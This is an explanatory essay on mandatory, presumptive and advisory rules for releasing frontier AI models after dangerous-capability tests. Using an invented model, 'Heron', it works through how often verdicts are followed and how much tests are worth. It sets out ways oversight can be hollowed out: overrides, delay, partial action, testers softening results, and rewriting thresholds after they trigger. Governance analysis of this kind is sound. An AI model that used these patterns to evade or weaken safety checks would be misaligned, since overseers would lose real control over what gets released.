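# Mandatory and presumptive rules for releasing AI models when test verdicts are not always acted on

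## What mandatory and presumptive rules do with a test result

A deployment rule ties a decision about an AI model to the result of a test. Before the result is known, a company or a regulator writes down what will happen if the model has a dangerous ability. The company might have to withhold the model, stop training it, or release it only with extra protections. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains an early official description of the practice, in which companies set risk thresholds ahead of time, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and are ready to pause if those mitigations are missing.

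AI companies began publishing policies of this sort in September 2023. METR, the research organisation that first proposed them, counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for safeguards or a halt. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting access. Nine policies, not all the same ones, set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Naver has conditions for halting a release but no capability thresholds, and Magic has thresholds but no conditions for halting a release. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that METR counted.

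### A test and its trigger

In an invented case, a company has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it on 1 June. Sixty trial customers already use it. The company is particularly worried that Heron could find unknown security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Its testing team gives Heron 100 tasks of this kind, and Heron solves 64. The company's policy requires it to withhold any model that solves 60 percent or more, and to withdraw the model from anyone who already has it.

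The 60 percent mark is the trigger, the test result at which the rule calls for action. The testing team is the evaluator, which runs the test and reports the verdict, in this case "threshold crossed". The chief executive, who can cancel the release, is the decision maker.

The score is only evidence about what the company really wants to know, which is whether Heron could help someone do serious damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "indicative thresholds" for pre-set scores of this kind, to keep them apart from the capability thresholds they stand in for. Evidence can mislead in both directions. Suppose 1,000 models take the same test, and 100 of them are in fact dangerous. The counts might come out like this:

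| Trigger (tasks solved) | Alarms on the 100 dangerous models | Dangerous models missed | False alarms on the 900 safe models | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 60 | 40 | 45 | 57 percent |
| 60 percent | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47 percent |
| 50 percent | 90 | 10 | 180 | 33 percent |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models for which the test raises the alarm, which is 80 percent at the 60 percent trigger. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe models for which it does so, which at the same trigger is 90 out of 900, or 10 percent. A stricter trigger raises the alarm on weaker evidence of danger, so 50 percent is the strictest of the three. Tightening the trigger from 70 to 60 percent catches 20 more dangerous models but adds 45 false alarms. Tightening it again to 50 percent catches only 10 more and adds 90 false alarms. A better test could reduce both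 kinds of error, but moving the trigger reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

OpenAI has used a very strict trigger in practice. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. It adds that some of OpenAI's evaluations can help to rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. A rule built on such tests will miss few models that have the capability, but it will raise many false alarms. A chief executive who knows that two alarms in three are false has a reason to doubt the next one.

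### Mandatory, presumptive and advisory rules

Under a mandatory rule, the decision maker must follow the verdict, with no permitted exceptions. Under a presumptive rule, the decision maker must follow it unless they give an accepted reason not to. Under an advisory rule, the verdict is only a recommendation. Three questions distinguish these rules, applied here to Heron's score of 64.

| | Mandatory | Presumptive | Advisory |
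|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts? | Heron stays back | Heron stays back | Heron goes out on 1 June |
| Who must justify themselves? | Nobody, since no reason for release counts | Whoever wants to release it | Whoever wants to hold it back |
| Who may grant an exception? | No one, short of changing the rule | The person or body that the rule names | Nobody needs one |

The terms "mandatory" and "presumptive" are also used in criminal sentencing, where American states have had guidelines of different strengths for about forty years. Minnesota's guidelines are presumptive, so judges may depart from the recommended sentence only in "substantial and compelling" circumstances, according to the State of Minnesota's *Departing from the Presumptive Guidelines Sentence*, and a higher court checks their reasons. In *State v. Bellanger* (1981), Chief Justice Sheran of the Minnesota Supreme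 Court found that the circumstances of a simple robbery did not justify a 48-month sentence and reduced it to the 30 months the guidelines presumed.

Maryland's sentencing guidelines are voluntary. The state's sentencing commission collects judges' reasons for departing from them, using a list of codes for common reasons, but offenders cannot contest a departure on appeal (MSCCSP, *Codes for Common Reasons for Departure from the Sentencing Guidelines*, 2025).

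An advisory rule can still require reasons. Michigan's sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2015, but judges must still consult the recommended range and justify the sentence they impose, so that a higher court can review it (Michigan Courts' *Sentencing Before and After Lockridge* quotes the ruling). A Michigan judge must give reasons for any sentence, inside the range or outside it, while a Minnesota judge who departs from the range must meet a set standard for departing.

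Writers also use these labels loosely. In a textbook account, Rutz-Burri and McLean use "mandatory" for guidelines that required judges to impose the presumed sentence unless aggravating or mitigating factors appeared on the record. Those guidelines are presumptive by the definitions above. AI policies need the same careful reading, because a policy that includes the words "we will not deploy" may also include, a few pages away, a clause that lets someone accept the remaining risk.

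An override is a decision not to take the action the verdict calls for. It breaches a mandatory rule but may be a legitimate exception to a presumptive one. Adherence is the probability that the decision maker takes the action when the verdict calls for it.

The same adherence rate can result from different behaviour. At the 50 percent trigger in the first table there are 270 alarms, 90 of them correct. If decision makers act on 70 percent of the alarms, they withhold 189 models. If they choose blindly, 63 of those models are dangerous and 126 are safe. If they know something about the models that the test does not detect, they might instead withhold 81 dangerous models and 108 safe ones. This second pattern is selective adherence, in which adherence is higher for correct alarms than for false ones because decision makers use extra information when they override the test. A presumptive rule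 relies on decision makers having such information and using it honestly.

### From the evaluator to the board

In a large AI company, several people or groups usually handle a verdict. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes this process in unusual detail. Staff run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. The group then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision.

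The chief executive's office holds the power in this chain. OpenAI says the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. Leadership also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. The board has the formal power to reverse decisions, but it can use that power only if it learns of a problem.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar links. Internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after the decision. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the argument for going ahead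 relies heavily on the claim that the company's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

The rule may require something other than a halt at the end of such a chain. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, describes the risk report as a way for Anthropic to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. A company that publishes such a report and proceeds has followed its rule. Readers therefore need to know which action a rule required before they can interpret any figure for adherence.

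A test result may also bear on more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's protections among research, internal deployment and external deployment. A company can still use a model it doesn't release, so withholding the model from the public doesn't settle whether to deploy it internally.

### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

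Heron's 100 tasks are a capability test. The evaluator wants to know the most that anyone could get out of the model, so it removes obstacles. OpenAI, for example, tests a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better techniques.

A safeguard test takes the model's ability as given and examines the protections around it. Testers try to get past the model's refusals, check how reliably monitoring catches misuse, and measure how long the company takes to close a known loophole. OpenAI records the findings in a separate Safeguards Report. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report series, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, also treats assessing how well protections work as a separate task.

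Running the capability test again on the protected model is a poor way to merge the two. If Heron solves 64 tasks before it is trained to refuse and 5 afterward, the drop shows that it refuses the test's wording. It is little evidence of how Heron would respond to a patient attacker who rephrases the request two hundred times. OpenAI abandoned this method in 2025 and called it "flawed".

Many rules therefore depend on two verdicts, one on capability and one on whether the safeguards suffice. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, and *Path to Astra* found that the model needed stronger safeguards. Releasing a model that has crossed a threshold is not an override if its safeguards have passed. But the second verdict leaves more room for judgement. OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its advisory group must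 still judge whether all of them together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A decision maker who would hesitate to dispute a score of 64 may find it easier to conclude that the safeguards are sufficient.

### Five gaps between verdict and action

An open override is the simplest way for Heron's verdict to have no effect. The chief executive reads the verdict, writes a memo arguing that the tasks were too easy, and releases the model on 1 June.

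Delay is less visible. The chief executive accepts the verdict in principle but orders a second round of tests, which will take five weeks, while the sixty trial customers keep their access. More testing can be proper, and it is a standing option for OpenAI's advisory group. It becomes a gap when the model stays in use after the rule called for action.

Partial action means the company does only some of what the rule prescribes. It might cancel Heron's public launch but forget the trial customers, or install a filter that covers only some of the traffic. This can happen unintentionally. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a news article on an Anthropic risk report, says that from May 2025 to April 2026, some of the traffic through which outside contractors gathered human ratings of models bypassed biological-safety filters that should have been active. This involved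 about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic re-examined the material, found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations, and concluded after manual review that none clearly gave anyone significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because a protection it believed was on had been off for months.

A verdict can also become more lenient before anyone reports it. Heron's testers decide that 12 of the 100 tasks were faulty, all of them tasks that Heron had solved. The new score is 52 out of 88, or 59 percent, and they report "threshold not crossed". The tasks may really have been faulty. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" as well as scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible given how rough the tests are, but it also means that a score above the cutoff does not settle the verdict.

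Finally, the company can rewrite the rule after the trigger fires. If it moves the trigger to 70 percent, Heron complies. Such evasion can be hard to tell from routine revision. All twelve policies in METR's count provide for their own revision, and Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include two updated capability thresholds among the changes since the previous report. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was also tightening its safeguards at the time. To tell evasion from routine revision, it helps to know whether the change came after the test result and whether it allowed the release of the model that had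 triggered the rule.

Only open overrides are easy to count, because each leaves a verdict, a decision that contradicts it and, under a presumptive rule, a written reason. Counting delays requires a deadline and a starting date, and the starting date may be unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence about Astra on 18 August 2026, two weeks before the firm finding, and a delay could be measured from either date. Counting partial action requires a standard for complete action and someone to inspect what was done. A softened verdict is never recorded as an alarm, so it doesn't lower adherence as strictly defined. If the rule is rewritten, a result that raised an alarm under the old rule looks like a pass.

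The effect on the figures can be large. If evaluators soften the results for 40 of the 270 models that crossed the 50 percent trigger, and companies rewrite the rule for another 15, 215 alarms remain on record. Of these, decision makers openly override 30, act late on 25 and act only in part on 20. An outsider who counts only open overrides would find that companies followed 185 of 215 verdicts, or 86 percent. They act fully and on time in 140 of the 270 cases, or 52 percent.

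## How much a test is worth when its verdict is only sometimes followed

A test of an AI model prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. A company that releases Heron whatever its score gains nothing from the 100 tasks. If it instead withholds every model over the trigger, it prevents some disasters but also holds back some harmless models. When a company follows only some verdicts, the test's value depends on how often it follows them and which ones it follows.

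### When an alarm is worth acting on

The standard way to reason about this comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Suppose treatment does eight units of good to a sick patient and one unit of harm to a healthy one. If one patient in nine is sick, treating all nine does eight units of good and eight of harm, so the doctor breaks even. The doctor should therefore treat when the probability of disease is above one in nine, or 11 percent. The general formula for this threshold is

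harm / (harm + benefit)

The same arithmetic applies to withholding an AI model. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C the loss from withholding a safe one. The company should withhold a model when the probability that it is dangerous is above C / (C + L). With L = 8 and C = 1, this threshold is again 11 percent. These values are only for illustration, and any real estimate of L would be very rough.

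The threshold also implies that 60 percent is the best of the three triggers considered earlier for Heron's test. Of the models that score between 60 and 70 percent, 31 percent are dangerous, which is above the threshold, so the trigger should be low enough to include them. Of those that score between 50 and 60 percent, only 10 percent are dangerous, which is just short of the threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer also worked out when a doctor should test at all. If the disease is very unlikely, even a positive result leaves its probability below the treatment threshold. If it is very likely, even a negative result leaves it above. The test can change the decision only between these two limits. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both. For an AI test with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, they become:

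- lower limit: f·C / (f·C + s·L)
- upper limit: (1 − f)·C / ((1 − f)·C + (1 − s)·L)

A test with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 is useful when the probability of danger lies between 3 and 33 percent. The company should release the model if the probability is below that range and withhold it if the probability is above, without waiting for a score in either case.

### Adding adherence to the calculation

Those limits assume that the decision maker always follows the verdict. To drop that assumption, let p be the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it. Let a1 be adherence after a correct alarm and a0 adherence after a false one. Compared with releasing the model untested, the test is worth

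V = p·s·a1·L − (1 − p)·f·a0·C

The first term is the gain from avoiding the loss L, which requires that the model is dangerous, the test raises the alarm and the decision maker acts on it. The second term is the harm to the company when the model is safe but the test raises the alarm and the decision maker acts on it.

A cruder test than Heron's might have s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. With p = 0.1, L = 8 and C = 1, if decision makers follow every alarm, the gain is 0.64 and the loss is 0.18, so the test is worth 0.46 per model. The unit is the loss from withholding one safe model, so testing 1,000 models is worth as much as avoiding withholding 460 safe ones. If decision makers follow a mandatory rule only 60 percent of the time, the value falls to 0.276 per model.

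Releasing the model untested is the right comparison here because p is 10 percent, below the 11 percent threshold. If p were 20 percent, a company with no test would do better to withhold every model, which would be worth 0.8 per model more than releasing them all. The test would be worth 1.12 at full adherence, which is still more than the blanket halt. At 60 percent adherence it would be worth only 0.67, which is less. Testing beats a blanket halt when p is below 33 percent at full adherence, but only when p is below about 17 percent at 60 percent adherence, provided the company would stick to the halt.

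### Equal adherence leaves the best trigger where it was

If decision makers follow correct and false alarms equally often, a1 and a0 are the same number, a, and the formula becomes

V = a·[p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·C]

The part in brackets is the value at full adherence. Lower adherence reduces it by the same proportion at every trigger, so the ranking of triggers stays the same. On Heron's test, the 60 percent trigger is best at both full and 50 percent adherence. The 70, 60 and 50 percent triggers are worth 435, 550 and 540 per 1,000 models at full adherence, and about 218, 275 and 270 at 50 percent adherence.

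Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, found the same thing for weather warnings. If a fixed share of the public acts on every warning, the best probability threshold for issuing one does not depend on that share.

Adherence still affects whether the test is worth its cost. If the crude test costs 0.3 per model, it is worth running at full adherence, where its value is 0.46, but not at 60 percent adherence, where its value is less than 0.3.

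Equal adherence is a strong assumption. It means people ignore alarms for reasons unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, and that they ignore the same share of alarms wherever the trigger is set.

### When adherence depends on the trigger

Suppose the crude test has two possible triggers. The strict trigger, described above, has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. The lax trigger has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. When the test's verdicts are always followed, the strict trigger is slightly better, at 0.46 against 0.435.

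If decision makers follow half of the strict trigger's alarms and 90 percent of the lax trigger's, the strict trigger is worth 0.23 and the lax one 0.39. Out of every 100 dangerous models, the company withholds 40 under the strict trigger and 54 under the lax one, even though the lax trigger raises fewer alarms.

Much less than this would change the ranking, because the strict trigger had only a small lead. If adherence to the lax trigger is 90 percent, the lax trigger is better once adherence to the strict one drops below 85 percent. In Heron's test, the 60 percent trigger has a bigger lead over the 70 percent trigger, so adherence to it would have to fall from 90 to 71 percent before the company should switch.

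Adherence might fall under a stricter trigger because more of its alarms are false. The chance that the model is dangerous is 31 percent after an alarm from the strict trigger and 57 percent after one from the lax trigger. A chief executive who privately wants to be 40 percent sure of the danger before cancelling a launch will ignore the strict trigger's alarms and follow the lax trigger's.

Doctors' own thresholds for treating a patient are often well above the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues review two surveys that asked health professionals how likely tuberculosis must be before they would treat it. The average answer was 52.5 percent among 28 professionals in Rwanda and 25 percent among 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits were between 2 and 12 percent. One explanation is that doctors mind causing a death by needless treatment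 more than allowing one by failing to treat. An executive might similarly mind cancelling a harmless product more than C allows for. That executive would override the rule because they weigh the stakes differently, and need not know anything the test missed.

Roulston and Smith use Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf to work through the consequences. Answering a cry costs the village $60 of labour, whether or not there is a wolf, and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. If the villagers always came, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. But many of those cries would be false, and the villagers would start to ignore him.

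In the simplest version of the calculation, the share of people who respond equals the probability threshold at which the forecaster warns, so a 10 percent threshold gets a 10 percent response. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and the burden of responding is small compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58 percent. For the village's figures, the formula gives 59 percent. At that threshold, the village gets about two fifths of what the warnings would be worth if everyone obeyed them, compared with a tenth if the boy keeps to 10 percent. The UK Met Office used a 60 percent threshold for early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest imperfect compliance as a possible justification.

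Raising the threshold for a warning doesn't always help much. When responding costs a hundredth of the possible loss, a higher threshold can cut expected costs by more than half, but only if false alarms make people just slightly less willing to respond. Some people respond only when they are nearly certain, and forecasters can seldom offer that much certainty about rare events. In such cases, Roulston and Smith found savings below 5 percent. Similarly, if a company's leaders will halt a release only on near-proof of danger, moving the threshold will change the outcome little.

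The evidence that false alarms reduce adherence is mixed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. They complied less as the system gave more false alerts. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* notes that researchers had found little evidence of such an effect for tornado warnings, although intuition and theory suggest one.

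An action that fails is worse than an alarm that is ignored. Neither brings any benefit, but an ignored alarm causes no loss when the model is safe, while a failed action still causes the full loss. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to treatments that sometimes don't work. Suppose the company always acts, but its action prevents only half the harm, perhaps because trial customers keep their access. The crude test is then worth 0.14, compared with 0.23 if the company takes a fully effective action half the time. The threshold for acting also rises from 11 to 20 percent, which is a reason to use a laxer trigger.

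### When discretion beats full enforcement

Compared with a mandatory rule that everyone follows, a presumptive rule gains the company C for each safe model it releases despite an alarm and costs it L for each dangerous one. The presumptive rule is therefore better when

(1 − p)·f·(1 − a0)·C > p·s·(1 − a1)·L

The table applies this to the crude test with its strict trigger.

| Rule | Correct alarms followed (a1) | False alarms followed (a0) | All alarms followed | Value per model |
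|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, fully enforced | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0.46 |
| Mandatory, often broken | 60 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent | 0.276 |
| Presumptive, well-informed overrides | 90 percent | 30 percent | 48 percent | 0.522 |
| Presumptive, poorly informed overrides | 40 percent | 30 percent | 33 percent | 0.202 |

In the most valuable arrangement in the table, decision makers reject more than half of the alarms. Someone who saw only the overall adherence figures would rank the arrangement below the mandatory rule that decision makers often break, even though it is worth almost twice as much.

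Equivalently, overrides do more good than harm if fewer than one in nine of the overridden models are dangerous, the same 11 percent threshold as before. The dangerous share is 6 percent when overrides are well informed and 28 percent when they are poorly informed.

Overrides can draw on real information and still be no better than enforcing the rule. In the earlier example of selective adherence at Heron's 50 percent trigger, decision makers released 72 safe models and nine dangerous ones that full enforcement would have held back. The company gained 72 from the safe models and lost 72 from the dangerous ones, so it only broke even, although the decision makers knew a good deal about which alarms were false. If L were any higher, enforcing the rule would have been better.

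For AI, the loss L could be much larger than eight times the cost of a needless halt. If L alone rises, the mandatory rule improves relative to the presumptive rule, and with the well-informed overrides in the table it becomes the better of the two once L passes about 16. But little changes if dangerous models are also rarer in the same proportion. If they are a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, the presumptive rule is worth 0.52 and full enforcement 0.44.

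When dangerous models are rare, it is harder to learn how leaders use overrides. Testing 1,000 models would then produce about 200 false alarms and, on average, less than one correct alarm. The company would soon have a good estimate of how often its leaders override false alarms, but almost no record of what they do when an alarm is correct. When leaders follow 30 percent of false alarms, the presumptive rule does better than the mandatory rule at L = 8 and p = 0.1 only if they follow more than 80 percent of correct ones. For rare dangers, a claim that they would do so rests mostly on trust in their judgement.

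It may not be possible to fully enforce a mandatory rule either. If leaders follow the mandatory rule 60 percent of the time, they need to follow only 52 percent of correct alarms under the presumptive rule to match it. These comparisons treat adherence as fixed, although penalties and strategic behaviour can change it.

### Improving the test or improving adherence

A company can spend money on better tests or on getting its leaders to act on the tests it already has. Health economists have studied a similar choice. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) recommended treatments but had no power to make doctors follow its guidance. *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) sets out a framework with four cells, which combine current or perfect information about a treatment with current or perfect implementation.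 Implementation means the share of eligible patients who get the treatment that the evidence favours.

One of their examples is orlistat, an obesity drug that NICE had recommended and about half of eligible patients were taking. The figures are expected values per patient, after subtracting costs.

| | Current information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Current implementation | £82 | £82 |
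| Perfect implementation | £163 | £187 |

Giving the drug to every eligible patient on the existing evidence would be worth £81 per patient, or £6.8 million across the eligible population. If implementation were already perfect, removing all uncertainty about the drug would be worth another £24 per patient, or £2 million. These figures are upper limits, so a campaign to change prescribing that costs more than £6.8 million cannot be worthwhile, and a cheaper one may not be either. Fenwick and colleagues used simplified calculations meant to demonstrate the method.

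The relative value of better information and better implementation differed between treatments. NICE had advised against removing healthy wisdom teeth as a precaution, but 80 percent of the patients concerned still had them removed. There was very little doubt about the right decision, so more research was worth practically nothing, while changing practice was worth up to £5.7 million. For the flu drug zanamivir, which hardly anyone was receiving, better information and better implementation were worth similar amounts, £5.6 million and £6.6 million.

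In the top row of the orlistat table, perfect information adds no value because Fenwick and colleagues first assume that the same share of patients will take the drug whatever the research finds. The equivalent would be a company that released the same share of its models whatever the tests found. In the formula for AI tests, decision makers respond to the verdict, though not always, so a better test has some value even at low adherence. The next table shows the four cells for the crude test. A perfect test would catch every dangerous model and raise no false alarms.

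| | Crude test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders follow 60 percent of alarms | 0.276 | 0.48 |
| Leaders follow every alarm | 0.46 | 0.80 |

When adherence is 60 percent, perfecting the test is worth slightly more than perfecting adherence. Below about 58 percent, perfecting adherence is worth more. For example, a company that acts on half its alarms would gain more from acting on all of them than from a test that never made a mistake. Improving both is worth more than the sum of the separate gains, because each improvement makes the other more valuable.

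Fenwick and colleagues show that new information can also have negative value if it moves practice in the wrong direction, which can happen when people misunderstand a finding or care about something else. For example, a company might cut the crude test's false-alarm rate from 20 to 15 percent. If the new report is so hard to read that adherence drops from 60 to 50 percent, the improved test is worth 0.25, less than the old test's 0.276.

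### What one more test is worth

No test gives perfect information, so the practical question is whether one more imperfect study is worth its cost. *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) examines a trial of two lung cancer drugs, cisplatin and carboplatin. Existing evidence slightly favoured cisplatin, but doctors used the two drugs equally.

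If every doctor switched at once to the drug the trial favoured, the trial would be worth £24.99 million. When Andronis and Barton assumed instead that the better drug's share would rise by five percentage points a year, from 50 to 75 percent, the value fell to £8.04 million. A £10 million trial would gain about £15 million under the first assumption and lose almost £2 million under the second.

The adjusted figure depends on what would happen without the trial. Andronis and Barton assumed that doctors would stay evenly split, so part of the £8.04 million comes from getting them to use a drug that the evidence already favoured. If every patient received cisplatin straight away, with no trial, the gain would be £9.04 million. In their letter about the article, *Expected value of sample information with imperfect implementation*, Eckermann and Willan (2016) called for "appropriate counterfactual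 consideration". Likewise, before paying for another AI evaluation, a company should ask what it would gain by acting on the results it already has.

In the lung cancer example, uptake rises at the same speed however convincing the trial is. Willan and Eckermann (2010), in *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation*, developed a method without the usual assumption that everyone adopts whichever treatment the current evidence favours. They found that removing this assumption could have a "profound effect" on the best size for a trial and on its expected gain. Willan explains in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials* that the chance of a patient getting the new treatment depends on the strength of the evidence, measured as the estimated benefit divided by its standard error.

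Willan's example shows why the assumption about adoption matters. An earlier trial had found an 88 percent chance that adding antibiotics to the treatment of chronic indigestion was worth the cost. If all doctors would adopt the antibiotics on that evidence, a second trial delays treatment that patients would otherwise get. With realistic recruitment, the 15 months between enrolling the last patient and finishing the analysis would alone cost patients the equivalent of $8.7 million, and no second trial of any size would be worthwhile. But if most doctors wouldn't adopt the antibiotics on an 88 percent chance, few patients lose anything by waiting, and a second trial might persuade the doctors.

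*Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (Heath, 2021) gives a method for more complicated decisions. In its example, a new treatment has a 57 percent chance of being better value than standard care. On average it is worth $5,600 more per patient, but no doctor uses it. Heath assumes that doctors start to adopt the treatment when the chance passes 60 percent, and that all of them use it once the chance reaches 100 percent. Further evidence is then valuable both because it may correct the decision and because it may persuade doctors to follow it.

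Under these assumptions, Heath compares three possible studies. A 60-patient study of side effects is worth about $6,100 per future patient, a 400-patient randomised trial of effectiveness about $1,800, and a 100-patient study of quality of life about $1,900. The smallest study is worth the most because side effects are the largest source of uncertainty in the decision. The assumptions include the shape of the adoption curve, which Heath acknowledges may be hard to determine in practice.

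A study can be worth doing even when it has no chance of changing the recommendation. In *Assessing the expected value of research*, Grimm, Dixon and Stevens (2015) separately estimate the value of improving the decision about a new screening test for premature birth and the value of increasing the test's use. One proposed study would not improve the decision, but experts expected its results to increase use of the test, which made the study worth about £424,000 over ten years. If the results arrived three years after the decision, the study would be worth £335,000.

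A company gets the same two benefits by adding a second test to the crude one. Suppose it runs the second test only if the first raises an alarm, and withholds the model only if the second raises one too. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the two together catch 64 percent of dangerous models and flag 4 percent of safe ones.

If leaders follow every alarm, the second test raises the value from 0.46 to 0.476, a gain of 0.016. If they follow half of all alarms, confirmed or not, the gain is 0.008. But the chance of danger rises from 31 percent after one alarm to 64 percent after two. If that persuades leaders to follow 90 percent of confirmed alarms, rather than the half they would follow without confirmation, the value rises from 0.23 to 0.43, almost entirely because they are more likely to act on an alarm.

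It would be cheaper for the leaders to act on the first alarm. The second test will add less information if it tends to miss the same problems as the first, which is likely when the same team designs both. If the model stays in use during the second test, some of the harm may happen before the company acts. If a tenth of the harm happens by then, the gain drops from 0.20 to 0.15.

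## Game theory: how tightly to bind a decision maker who can break the rule

The calculations so far treated adherence as a fixed number, such as 60 percent. But Heron's chief executive chooses whether to follow the verdict, and that choice depends on the downsides of obeying the rule and of breaking it. A company can change those downsides by tightening the rule, though doing so may also change what its testers report. Stopping also has a bigger downside when a rival keeps going.

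### Promises that stop being worth keeping

People who write a deployment rule may fully intend to follow it and still have good reason to break it later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained it with the example of houses on a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but if people do, the government's best response is to pay for dams and levees. Builders expect this, so they ignore any promise not to protect them and build anyway, and the government then pays for the protection.

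The government in this example looks ahead, and its goals never change. At every stage it takes the best action available, given what has already happened. It still does worse than a government that could bind itself, because the builders' decision depended on what they expected it to do later. Once the houses exist, threatening to leave them unprotected can't discourage anyone from building them. The committee that awarded the authors the 2004 Nobel Prize described time inconsistency as the article's key insight.

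The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose Heron's developers could add safeguards during training, and the company would lose 2 if they did. Without the safeguards, the test raises the alarm, and the company must either withhold Heron and lose 10 or release it and lose 6 in expected harm. It would then choose release. The developers foresee this and skip the safeguards, which are tedious to build, so the company loses 6. If the company could bind itself to withhold Heron after an alarm, the developers would add the safeguards to keep their work from being shelved, and the company would lose only 2.

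This argument supports a mandatory rule only if someone responds to the rule in advance. If the developers would skip the safeguards anyway, binding the company raises its loss from 6 to 10. The argument also leaves out anything the decision maker privately knows when the alarm sounds.

### Freedom up to a limit

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a decision maker who has such private knowledge but is also biased. In their model, a person decides how much freedom to leave their future self over some savings. The future self will know how badly they need the money, but will also be tempted to spend too much of it. They will choose spending c and savings k to maximise

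θU(c) + βW(k)

whereas the person planning ahead would want them to maximise θU(c) + W(k). U and W are the benefits of spending now and of saving. θ is the need for money now, which only the future self observes. β is between 0 and 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation. Without temptation, it would be best to leave the future self completely free. If there were nothing to learn, it would be best to leave no choice at all.

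To apply the model to Heron, suppose that after an alarm the right number of its sixty trial customers to leave with access is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. That number depends on facts only the chief executive knows, such as which customers are in the middle of repairing serious flaws. The chief executive gives the harm from continued access half its proper weight (β = 0.5) and so wants to keep twice the right number. The table compares four rules by average squared error, which makes a mistake of ten customers four times as bad as a mistake of five.

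| Rule after an alarm | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The chief executive chooses freely | 300 |
| Every customer loses access | 300 |
| Exactly 15 customers keep access | 75 |
| The chief executive chooses, up to a limit of 20 | 33 |

Withdrawing the model from everyone does as badly here as having no rule. The limit does best because it lets the chief executive use their knowledge when the need is small and prevents the worst excesses when the need is large. An unbiased chief executive would never keep more than 30 customers, so a limit of 30 blocks only excessive choices. The best limit is lower, at 20, which is the average right number in the cases where the chief executive would like to exceed that limit.

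A less biased chief executive should have more discretion. If they give the harm 80 percent of its proper weight, the best limit rises to 25. Letting them choose freely then gives an average squared error of 19, much lower than fixing the number at 15 would.

Amador and colleagues also worked out when a simple limit is the best rule of any kind. Let F(θ) be the share of cases in which the need is below θ, and f(θ) the density of cases at θ. The condition is that

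F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must not fall as θ rises, up to the point where the limit starts to bind. Roughly, greater needs must not become rarer too abruptly. The condition holds in the Heron example, where all needs are equally common, and it holds for almost any pattern of needs if the bias is small. Where it fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that also forbids some choices in the middle of the range. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the article's other results. They showed that the best rule can include a pure waste of resources, even for the people with the greatest need.

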